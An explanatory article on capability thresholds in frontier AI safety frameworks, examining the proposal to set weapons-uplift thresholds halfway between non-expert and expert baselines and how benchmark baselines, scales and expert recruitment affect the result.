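# Capability thresholds set at a fraction of human expert performance

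## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which the developer must take further safety measures. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models use these thresholds to prepare for a few severe dangers, mainly models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with large cyberattacks, or act outside human control. The threshold is usually set at the point where a model can do for its user what a human expert could. Some researchers want it lower, for example halfway between what an untrained person and an expert can do. The better choice depends on what the available tests can detect and on the consequences of setting the threshold too high or too low.

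A threshold matters because reaching it triggers a commitment by the developer. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development until it does. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the paper at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such commitments, and he discloses the financial interest.

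In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person, in a back-and-forth conversation, well enough that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" mean more than 10 percent, and he assumes the person has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money but no deep expertise. Y has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Both are hard to do. When Karnofsky wrote, users could get past nearly any refusal with the right pattern of dialogue, known as jailbreaking, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. An open-weight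 model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run or retrain, fails the second condition as soon as it is released.

Companies typically apply two thresholds in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A model that crosses the first, the capability threshold, needs safeguards. The second determines whether the model, with those safeguards, is fit for release or further training. A low capability threshold therefore requires a developer to do more testing and add safeguards, but it prevents release or further training only if those safeguards are inadequate.

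Part of the appeal of capability thresholds is political. Karnofsky points out that people who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who expect them late or never, because the second group expects to pay for little beyond the tests. Lowering the threshold weakens that agreement somewhat, since the sceptics may then have to pay for safeguards on models they consider harmless.

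### Ability, risk and computing power

A risk threshold may seem a more natural way to limit harm than a capability threshold, because it directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Regulators in other industries use such limits routinely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper's AI equivalent still lacks numbers: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to do X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

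Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. A company can use them to hold weapons risk and cyber risk to the same expected number of deaths, whereas capability thresholds set separately for each may allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever it built is acceptable.

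Risk is hard to estimate. Past incidents supply little data, so any probability has to rest on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. And a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. A model's abilities are much easier to test, since one can set it a task and mark the answer. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and set a capability threshold at the level where risk would exceed that limit. The company would then rely mainly on this threshold for its decisions.

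Companies had done little of this groundwork when the three authors looked at their policies in 2024. The companies seemed to consider whether a capability could lead to catastrophe, but not how likely that was. This omission can make a threshold too strict, because the people who would misuse a model may lack access to it, or society may strengthen its defences. It could presumably make a threshold too lax as well. An "expert level" threshold describes an ability but rests on a guess about risk, and without a risk estimate there is no obvious way to check that guess.

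Lawmakers have used a cruder measure, the compute threshold, which is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, imposed reporting duties above 10^26. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can forecast it before training starts. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a small model with harmful abilities may fall below the threshold, while large, harmless models above it overwhelm evaluators. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds. By early 2025, they were the most common kind in company policies.

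### Benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model is dangerous. As Karnofsky describes it, determined amateurs would get basic equipment, public sources and the model, a control group would get the same without the model, and the organisers would see which group managed to produce and release a weapon. Every test in use is a substitute for this experiment, and the substitutes differ in how closely they resemble it and how much they cost.

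The cheapest tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. A developer can run one quickly on each new version. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Because the questions are easier than the real undertaking, a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through it. A model that does well may have the knowledge and still be a poor guide, or it may have met similar questions in training. Leading models were already doing well by February 2025, when Raman, Madkour and colleagues reported in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that these models had reached PhD-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and beat specialists on some tasks, but that their help with carrying out an attack remained limited. Once all new models score near the top, which is called saturation,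 the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and a high score is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

In red teaming, specialists question the model over many exchanges and try to get harmful help from it. The sessions are closed, so the testers can use details too sensitive for a public question set. Raman and colleagues rate the method as more accurate than benchmarks but more expensive, because it takes so much expert labour. They repeat earlier advice to run the benchmarks first and bring in the red team when a score raises concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends red teaming to find out whether a model can generate or assess ideas for a biological threat. Red teaming is a weaker guide to how an untrained person would fare with the same model, because a novice may lack the specialist's ability to ask the right questions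 and recognise wrong answers.

Uplift studies measure how much more people achieve with a model than with other tools alone. In a typical study, one group has the internet, another has the internet and the model, and experts grade both groups' work without needing to take part themselves. Participants may write plans on paper or carry out laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. Karnofsky describes the laboratory versions as relatively expensive and slow. They come closest to observing a real attempt at the dangerous task, which can't be tested directly, but they still use volunteers and proxy tasks. A small study may also leave too much uncertainty to tell whether the model has crossed the threshold, which Raman and colleagues would address with a larger sample.

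None of these tests can show that a model lacks an ability. A different prompt, further training or better tools might have produced a higher score, and results can depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. The Forum's biosafety brief therefore recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence, but says that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

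Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests working backwards from the hardest test that a developer could feasibly run, such as having the model talk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Cheaper tests would then cover abilities that a model needs to pass the hard one. If a model passed the hard test too, the developer would have no practical way left to rule out the danger and should act as though it were real. His earlier paper allows for acting sooner. Because most tests are easier than the real task, a developer can leave a "buffer", a deliberate safety margin between the threshold and the level believed to be dangerous, and bring in safeguards when results suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

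### Why experts became the yardstick

Karnofsky measures models against people because he wants to avoid pure speculation. A machine that can affect the world in arbitrary ways is hard to reason about, so he asks what would happen if a system with the cognitive skills of a particular kind of expert could be copied, run at scale and given to many users. For example, only a small share of the population has the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and few of those people would ever want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to everyone with access to the model.

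This argument assumes that remote advice is enough for a novice to succeed, which is not obvious. The Forum's biosafety brief notes that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory or to dangerous materials. Researchers can test the assumption without AI by giving some participants a chat channel to a human expert and comparing them with participants who have none. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that experiments of this sort were under way. A threshold at expert level already includes a safety margin if novices fail even with a real expert's help, but it is too high if they succeed with mediocre help.

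A second threat is that a model replaces experts or speeds them up. Karnofsky gives this threat separate "tripwires", his word for capabilities that should trigger burdensome precautions. One is a model that lets several moderately resourced state weapons programmes do at least as well as a well-resourced team of top experts could in 2023. Another is a model that does the work of the main research teams at a leading AI company for a similar total cost. This could amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers to a field whose top teams number a few hundred each. Companies have not converged on this threat as they have on help to novices. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people, although several companies' policies also cover help to highly skilled people.

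A threshold expressed as a fraction of expert performance fits the threat from novices much better than the threat from trained weapons scientists. Novices start near the bottom of the scale, so it makes sense to measure how far up a model moves them. Because a scientist is already at the top, the relevant measure is how much further or faster the scientist gets with the model's help. A model that scores well below experts overall could still provide that help by taking over the routine part of the work.

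### From Seoul to Berkeley

The proposal for a halfway threshold grew out of an international commitment that did not specify where thresholds should be set. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the companies. Each framework was to explain when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company mitigated it, and the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. They could define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which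 people would use the model. At the same summit, twenty-seven countries and the EU announced that they also intended to define thresholds.

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity set out to propose candidate thresholds. They held a round table on 12 November 2024 and published a working paper that month, which covered only malicious uses and sorted them by capability. An online workshop followed on 16 December. The revised paper, by Raman and colleagues, appeared in February 2025 and took a much broader view of intolerable risk, which included discrimination, misinformation and mass unemployment. Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds that were "good, not perfect", and preferred to err on the side of safety where evidence was thin. One of their recommendations for weapons was the halfway rule, which sets a threshold midway between the non-expert baseline (the score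 that untrained people reach without the model) and the expert baseline (the score that qualified people reach).

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) sought views on thresholds from 166 experts and through a public consultation between August and October 2024. Their paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describes it as still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. For thresholds tied to human performance, the open question is whether to set them at expert level or below it, and if below, how far.

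## What "halfway to expert level" means

Raman and colleagues first mention the halfway figure in a parenthesis, among their general principles for setting thresholds. They note that Anthropic defines its most serious level of weapons capability by human expertise. They think a safety margin below that level is necessary, especially for models whose developer plans to publish the weights, and suggest, for example, "setting a threshold at halfway to human expert levels". They do not specify here what baseline to measure from, which test a developer should use, or whether to score the model or a person using it. They give more detail in a case study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the halfway rule is one of three tests.

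### The three weapons tests

In the case study, a model presents an intolerable risk if it meets any applicable test at any relevant stage of an attack. The applicable test depends on how evaluators rate the model's effect:

- If they estimate an attacker's probability of success, the threshold is a rise of at least 25 percentage points.
- If they rate an attack plan for accuracy, completeness or a similar quality on a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold is again a rise of at least 25 points.
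- If they rate the effect in other terms and compare it with human experts, the threshold is halfway from the non-expert baseline to the expert baseline, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

All these increases are absolute, so a rise in an attacker's chance of success from 4 to 5 percent counts as one percentage point, although it is a relative increase of 25 percent. One evaluation can produce more than one kind of rating. When Meta tested Llama 3, for example, teams wrote fictitious attack plans, and specialists scored them for scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success.

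The 25-point test for probability of success is looser when applied to a whole attack than Karnofsky's worked example, in which a chance above 10 percent counts as substantial. A model that raised an amateur's chance from zero to 20 percent would cross Karnofsky's threshold but not the Berkeley one. The test can be much stricter when applied to a single stage, because a 25-point gain at one stage may add very little to the chance of completing all of them.

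Raman and colleagues grade the size of a model's effect as "detectable", "substantial" or "severe". They want evaluations sensitive enough to pick up detectable effects, but they don't want to call such effects intolerable, because that would discourage developers from looking for them and because an effect can be statistically significant and still small. They define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, and "severe" as bringing a non-expert up to expert level. They place the weapons threshold at roughly the substantial level to leave a margin below severe.

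In footnote 33, Raman and colleagues equate "substantial" uplift with the "yellow line" from Anthropic's early testing, a 25-point rise in accuracy, and "severe" uplift with the "red line", where a non-expert reaches expert level. Anthropic itself had described the red line as a "substantial lowering of barriers", so they infer that the company tolerates more risk than they recommend. Two policies can therefore both set a threshold at "substantial" uplift and still differ by half the distance between a novice and an expert.

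The Berkeley paper isn't entirely consistent about the word "substantial" either. In footnote 10, on the use of models in sensitive sectors such as health care, a substantial increase marks a "critical" level of risk, distinctly lower than an intolerable one, but in the weapons case study a substantial increase is intolerable. The case study is the better guide to the halfway rule because it contains the numbers.

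Raman and colleagues present those numbers as illustrations and call the comparison with Anthropic's lines provisional. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers' summary of the paper for a general audience, repeats the call for adequate safety margins but leaves out the halfway figure. Their later work moves further from fixed lines. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises company thresholds that treat a model as risky on one side of a cut-off and safe on the other, and favours estimating probabilities and updating them as evidence arrives. The halfway rule is such a cut-off, and a score one point higher can reverse its result.

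### The formula

In symbols, the threshold T is

T = N + f(E − N)

where N is the non-expert baseline, E is the expert baseline and f is the fraction of the distance between them. The halfway rule sets f at 0.5. An expert-level threshold sets it at 1, and a value near 0 would catch almost any improvement. If untrained people score 20 on a test and experts score 60, the gap is 40 points and the halfway threshold is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. The safety margin, from the threshold up to expert level, is then 20 points.

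Because f is one half, an error in either baseline moves the threshold by half the size of that error. For example, if evaluators recruit unusually good experts and overestimate the expert baseline E by 10 points, the threshold rises by 5.

Half the expert's score is one of several quantities that sound like "halfway to expert level". In this example it is 30, which is 10 points below the halfway threshold. The two are equal only when untrained people score zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing earns about 25 percent. If experts get 50 percent, half their score is also 25 percent, so a model could reach that threshold while contributing nothing. The halfway rule avoids this because the non-expert baseline already includes lucky guesses.

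A percentile among experts is a different measure. The 50th percentile is the middle expert's score, which is the expert baseline itself if evaluators define that baseline as the median. Suppose five experts score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the non-expert baseline is 20. The expert median is 60, so the halfway threshold is 40, the same as the weakest expert's score. A model that "outperforms half of experts" is therefore well past halfway.

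The threshold is also different from solving half the tasks, which would be a score of 50 whatever the baselines are. On a test so hard that experts solve only 40 percent of the tasks, a typical expert would not reach 50.

### Narrow and wide gaps

The 10-point floor matters when experts and non-experts score close together. Suppose non-experts score 30 and experts score 40. The midpoint is 35, only 5 points above the non-expert score, so the floor raises the threshold to 40. A model then crosses the threshold only when people using it score as high as experts, which leaves no safety margin. If non-experts score 35 and experts score 40, the floor puts the threshold at 45, above expert level.

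With the 10-point floor, the threshold is the non-expert baseline plus half the gap or 10 points, whichever is larger. The floor applies whenever the gap is under 20 points. The wording could also mean that the 10-point condition determines whether the halfway test applies at all. In that case, there would be no halfway threshold when the gap is under 20 points, and the developer would need a different test.

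A floor makes sense because a study of ordinary size may be unable to distinguish a 5-point rise from chance. Ten points is close to the smallest rise that Raman and colleagues consider important. In footnote 16 they give a 10 percent increase on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of an effect that is detectable but less than significant. The drawback of the floor is that a developer can lose the safety margin by choosing a test that separates experts from novices poorly. A narrow gap may mean that expertise contributes little to the dangerous task, or that the questions are too easy or too hard to show what expertise contributes, and the formula gives the same result in either case.

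The 25-point tests don't use the expert baseline. They give the same threshold as the halfway rule only when the gap between novices and experts is 50 points. The table compares the thresholds for several pairs of baselines.

| Non-expert and expert baselines | Halfway rule, without the floor | Halfway rule, with the 10-point floor | Rise of 25 points | Half the expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
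| 20 and 60 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 20 and 70 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 10 and 90 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| 30 and 40 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 20 |

When the gap between the baselines is wide, the 25-point test is stricter. For baselines of 10 and 90, it stops a model that raises users' scores to 35, while the halfway rule allows scores up to 50. When the gap is narrow, the 25-point test can set the threshold above expert level, as it does for baselines of 30 and 40. The test's practical advantage is that evaluators need experts only to mark the exam, not to sit it.

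Raman and colleagues choose between these tests by type of rating, so two evaluators who classify a score differently could judge the same model differently. Suppose untrained people score 20 on their own and 42 with the model, while experts score 60. An evaluator who classifies the score as "accuracy" would find the 22-point rise too small to cross the threshold. One who treats it as a general measure of skill relative to experts would find that 42 exceeds the halfway threshold of 40. If a developer makes both kinds of rating, crossing either threshold is enough, so the disagreement matters most when a developer makes only one.

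### The midpoint depends on the scale

A group's progress from novice to expert level can be expressed as the fraction you get by dividing its score minus the novice score by the expert score minus the novice score. This fraction stays the same if the test is marked out of 20 instead of 100, or if the same number of points is added to everyone's score, which is an advantage over some other ways of measuring uplift.

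Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift by dividing the score of people with the model by the score of people without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 2 means the model doubles performance. They argue that the ratio allows comparison across very different measures, including subjective quality scores, but this is doubtful for a scale with an arbitrary starting point. On a scale from 1 to 10, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. If the same grades are relabelled from 0 to 9, it becomes a rise from 1 to 3, which is a tripling, while the halfway fraction stays the same.

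The ratio and the halfway rule also give very different results when novices can do almost nothing alone. If novices score zero unaided, any improvement makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. Under the halfway rule, with baselines of 0 and 60, a novice who scores 5 with the model has covered one-twelfth of the distance and remains far below the threshold of 30. At higher novice baselines, the ratio can be the more permissive measure. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Novices who score 20 unaided would need a perfect 100 to reach it, well above experts at 60.

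The halfway point changes when evaluators switch to a scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others. Statisticians often convert probabilities into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose novices succeed 5 percent of the time and experts 40 percent. In percentage points, the midpoint is 22.5 percent. The novices' odds are 1 to 19 and the experts' are 2 to 3. The midpoint in log-odds corresponds to the geometric mean of those odds (the square root of their product), which is about 0.187, or a success rate of about 15.8 percent. A model that raises novices' success rate to 18 percent therefore passes the halfway threshold in log-odds but not in percentage points.

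The difference is small in the middle of the range. For baselines of 20 and 60 percent, the midpoint is 40 percent in percentage points and about 38 percent in log-odds. Near the top, log-odds give a higher and therefore looser threshold. For baselines of 60 and 95 percent, the midpoint is 77.5 percent in percentage points and about 84 percent in log-odds.

Measures of time have the same problem. Suppose a novice needs 40 hours for a task and an expert needs 10. The halfway point is 25 hours if we average their times, but 16 hours if we average their speeds in tasks per hour. It is 20 hours if halfway means equal proportional savings on either side, since going from 40 to 20 and from 20 to 10 each halves the time. The choice matters because some developers have set thresholds by time or cost. Jackson and colleagues cite a proposal in an early OpenAI framework to count a model as high-risk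 if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks.

For a long task, "halfway" can also be measured by the chance of completing every step. Suppose a task has five necessary steps, and a novice succeeds at each step 50 percent of the time and an expert 90 percent. If the steps are independent, the novice completes the whole task about 3 percent of the time and the expert about 59 percent. A model that raises the novice to 70 percent per step closes half the gap on any single-step test, but the novice's chance of completing the whole task rises to about 17 percent, a quarter of the way to the expert's. To get halfway on the whole task, the novice would need about 79 percent per step. Raman and colleagues apply their tests to each stage of an attack, so their version of the halfway rule would be stricter here.

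The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points make sense for counting successful attacks, because each extra point adds the same expected number of successes per hundred attempts. Log-odds are better suited to comparing underlying ability, since moving someone from 1 to 5 percent may take a greater gain in skill than moving them from 41 to 45. Raman and colleagues state their increases as absolute percentages, so the natural reading of their halfway rule is in percentage points over the whole range of the test. A developer should still fix the scale before seeing any results, so that it can't choose whichever midpoint its model falls below.

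### Whose score counts

The formula gives a threshold but does not specify which score to compare with it. An evaluator could test the model alone or untrained people using it. In footnote 36, Raman and colleagues describe the halfway point as a "human-uplift effect" equal to half the difference between the non-expert baseline and the expert. Uplift is a change in what people achieve, so the score to compare is that of a novice using the model. This choice also fits the threat from novices.

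A model can pass the threshold when tested alone but fail when the test is how well people do with its help, or the reverse. Suppose untrained people score 20 without the model and experts score 60, so the halfway threshold is 40. A model might score 70 alone, above expert level, while untrained people who consult it score only 35, perhaps because they ask the wrong questions. Another model might score 30 alone but bring its users to 45 if they can do the parts it fails at, such as checking whether a plan is practical.

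When the Berkeley paper appeared, the leading models had already matched specialists on written tests of biology and chemistry, so a halfway rule applied to the models' own scores would have classed those models as intolerable. Applying the rule to novices who use the models requires experiments with people to determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The halfway rule requires only the scores of people with and without the model, plus expert scores for the upper baseline. Testing the model alone helps explain the result by showing whether users added anything to the model's output. This matters more as models become able to complete long tasks without assistance. If a novice can hand over the whole task, the novice's score should approach the model's own, and a low score may mean only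 that participants had not yet learned to delegate. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies to vary how much training participants get with the model and how often they can use it.

Even when the test subjects are novices, an average can hide the few who reach expert level. Suppose ten people use the model, and eight score 25 while two score 75. Their average is 35, below the halfway threshold of 40, yet two of the ten have passed the expert baseline of 60. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that research on malicious use must consider the worst case involving determined people, whereas ordinary studies of human-AI collaboration look for typical improvement. Raman and colleagues do not specify whether their rule applies to the average novice or the most successful ones.

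They do discuss uncertainty in the average. A developer could compare the threshold with either the average uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data. If novices with the model average 35 and the interval runs from 28 to 42, the average is below the threshold of 40 but the upper end is above it. Using the upper end would be more cautious and would give developers a reason to run larger studies.

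The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. Because refusals are so easily defeated, Raman and colleagues argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, and they want red teams to have versions that need no jailbreaking. A halfway test using such a version measures what novices can achieve when the model cooperates fully. If the test used the public version, with its refusals, a low score might show only that the participants were bad at jailbreaking.

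The formula doesn't suit users who are already experts. Their score without the model is the expert baseline, so the gap is zero and the midpoint is where they started. The 10-point floor would then require the model to lift them 10 points above expert level, which is no longer a halfway point. Raman and colleagues warn that baselines differ widely between novice and expert attackers and that evaluators must account for this, but they give no separate formula for experts. Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper on cyber threats finds the same omission in company policies, which often don't specify whether a threshold concerns the model's raw ability or its use by a novice or an expert. The paper warns that tests without expert users may underestimate the risk.

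## How expert and non-expert baselines are measured

Both baselines in the halfway rule depend heavily on who takes the test and under what conditions. Published expert baselines in biology range from about 22 to 80 percent.

### Why "expert level" varies so much

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely cited benchmark, asks about practical laboratory problems. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, many of which include images, and the answers are meant to be hard to find with a search engine. The experts who set the baseline answered only questions in their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They had internet access and scored 22.1 percent.

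BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA both test whether someone can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The template policy in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives an average expert score of 38.4 percent for BioLP-bench and an expert score of 79 percent for ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA is part of a larger set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, announced in *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024). The fourth benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each. AI Frontiers puts the expert baseline at 60 percent.

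| Benchmark | Questions | People behind the expert baseline | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology, many with images | Virologists in their own sub-fields, with internet access | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Graduate students | 38.4% |
| WMDP | Four-option questions on weapons-related knowledge | Human experts | About 60% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols | PhD-level scientists, with any tools except AI chat | 79% |

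An expert baseline reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the experts' skill. The virologists at the top of the table scored 22.1 percent, less than the roughly 25 percent a person would get on WMDP by guessing. They took a harder test, and are probably no less expert than the scientists at the bottom. A benchmark's designers want room to measure future models, so they have reason to choose questions that even specialists often get wrong.

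The format of the questions also affects the baseline, because people who don't know an answer can guess from a list of options but usually can't guess a short answer. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The expert baseline was 54 percent, 25 points below the multiple-choice figure. The format may not explain the whole drop, since different people took the two versions and OpenAI summarised their scores differently.

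Changing which test questions are used can matter much less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that need no images from a 279-question version of the VCT, and gives an expert score of 21.1 percent, one percentage point below the usual baseline.

An expert baseline measured on one test can't be used for another. A policy that sets its threshold "halfway to expert level" without naming a test lets the developer choose the test.

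### Who counts as an expert

The BioLP-bench experts were graduate students because more senior people were too expensive. The LAB-Bench experts were PhD-level scientists. Some of the 41-point difference between the two baselines may come from the choice of experts, although the questions also differ.

The people in a single expert baseline can have quite different backgrounds. In the expert baseline for *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, 74.4 percent of participants held doctorates, 17.9 percent had master's degrees and 7.7 percent had only bachelor's degrees. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warn that "expert" could include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat. For instance, a doctorate in plant genetics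 may be little evidence that someone can grow a virus.

SciPredict matched each person to questions in their own sub-field, as VCT did, and kept the people who set the baseline separate from those who built the benchmark. Both precautions make the baseline easier to interpret. Matching people to their speciality raises the score, while excluding the question writers lowers it by removing people who already know the answers.

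Matching experts to questions in their own specialty suits a threat in which a novice uses a model in place of the right specialist. It is less suited to representing one expert attempting a whole project, who would be strong at some stages and weak at others. That expert's score across all the questions would be lower than the matched baseline, and using it would also lower a threshold set at half of expert performance.

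Recruitment is another source of bias. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten professionals for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* through referrals, professional organisations and calls in cybersecurity communities. They selected from candidates who described their own qualifications in a questionnaire. This is a sensible way to find people who can break into a network, but the group may be more or less skilled than the profession as a whole.

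Few experts take part in even the most important tests. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its strongest models, could not replace the rare specialists that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed, but noted that the evaluations behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. These experts were judging the model's work rather than setting a baseline, but with only three people, replacing one could change the result in either case.

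### Time, tools and pay

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends testing both under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. This is difficult because a person and a model can have the same amount of time but very different budgets.

One of the Mythos 5.1 tests involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. People had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and an allowance of one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The outside reviewers estimated from token prices and researchers' pay that the people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They recommended a larger allowance for the model, since more computation is known to help models on difficult tasks. If the reviewers are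 right, the test may have understated what the model could do relative to an expert, and a developer relying on it could miss a dangerous ability.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI research, makes the comparison more evenly. It measures how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets their results. The same AI coding agent carries out the experiments in both cases, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. Every attempt is limited to 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours overall. Even so, the best model's runs cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the model might do substantially better with the same spending as the experts.

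LAB-Bench, by contrast, let the scientists use any tool except AI chat but gave the models no tools. Rodriques expected models to improve significantly on several of the tests once they had suitable tools. The human baseline is a fair record of what the scientists could do, but the models' scores understate what a model with suitable tools could do.

A time limit can also lower experts' scores. The ten cybersecurity professionals had four days of access to a university network of about 8,000 computers and up to ten hours of active work, whereas a commercial test like this usually lasts one or two weeks. They would presumably have found more security flaws with more time. Conditions were easier in another respect, though, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

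Participants also need a reason to try hard. LAB-Bench includes 41 multi-step questions on molecular cloning that should each take a trained biologist at least ten minutes. The human evaluators often decided these weren't worth their time, and Rodriques acknowledges that the baseline may be "unreasonably low" as a result. The cybersecurity professionals got a flat $2,000, so they earned nothing extra for finding more flaws. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting, which should produce a stronger baseline than giving them the task without preparation.

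McCaslin and colleagues point out that poorly motivated experts set too low a baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Under the halfway rule, the threshold is then also too low, so the developer gets more false alarms. A developer eager to release a model therefore has an incentive to recruit excellent experts and pay them well. This is good practice, but the same incentive could lead the developer to use only the few best scores.

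### Average, best or consensus

Evaluators have to reduce a group's scores to one baseline figure. OpenAI's system card does this in three ways across four biology tests. On virology troubleshooting, the baseline is the median expert's score. On open-ended ProtocolQA and a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (know-how learned by doing the work), it is a consensus score. On TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, it is the 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs, which is roughly the third-best expert's score, or 36.4 percent.

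The choice between a median and a consensus expert score can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In its earlier report on o1, OpenAI gave both scores for a tacit-knowledge test, 57 percent for the median expert and 80 percent for the consensus. If non-experts scored 25 percent, a threshold halfway between non-experts and experts would be 41 percent with the median and 52.5 percent with the consensus. A model that raised novices' scores to 45 percent would cross only the median-based threshold.

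A group's consensus answer can be more accurate than its typical member's because individual errors partly cancel out. If five experts each have a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, a majority will be right 68 percent of the time. The gain is smaller if the experts share a misconception. A consensus baseline makes sense when the threat is a model that replaces a team, but it is a demanding standard for a model that replaces a single adviser.

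TasteVal uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, for eight tasks, and at least two people tried each one. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, exceeds this baseline, which is more impressive than beating the average participant. But with an average of only three people per task, the best attempt depends a good deal on who was assigned to it.

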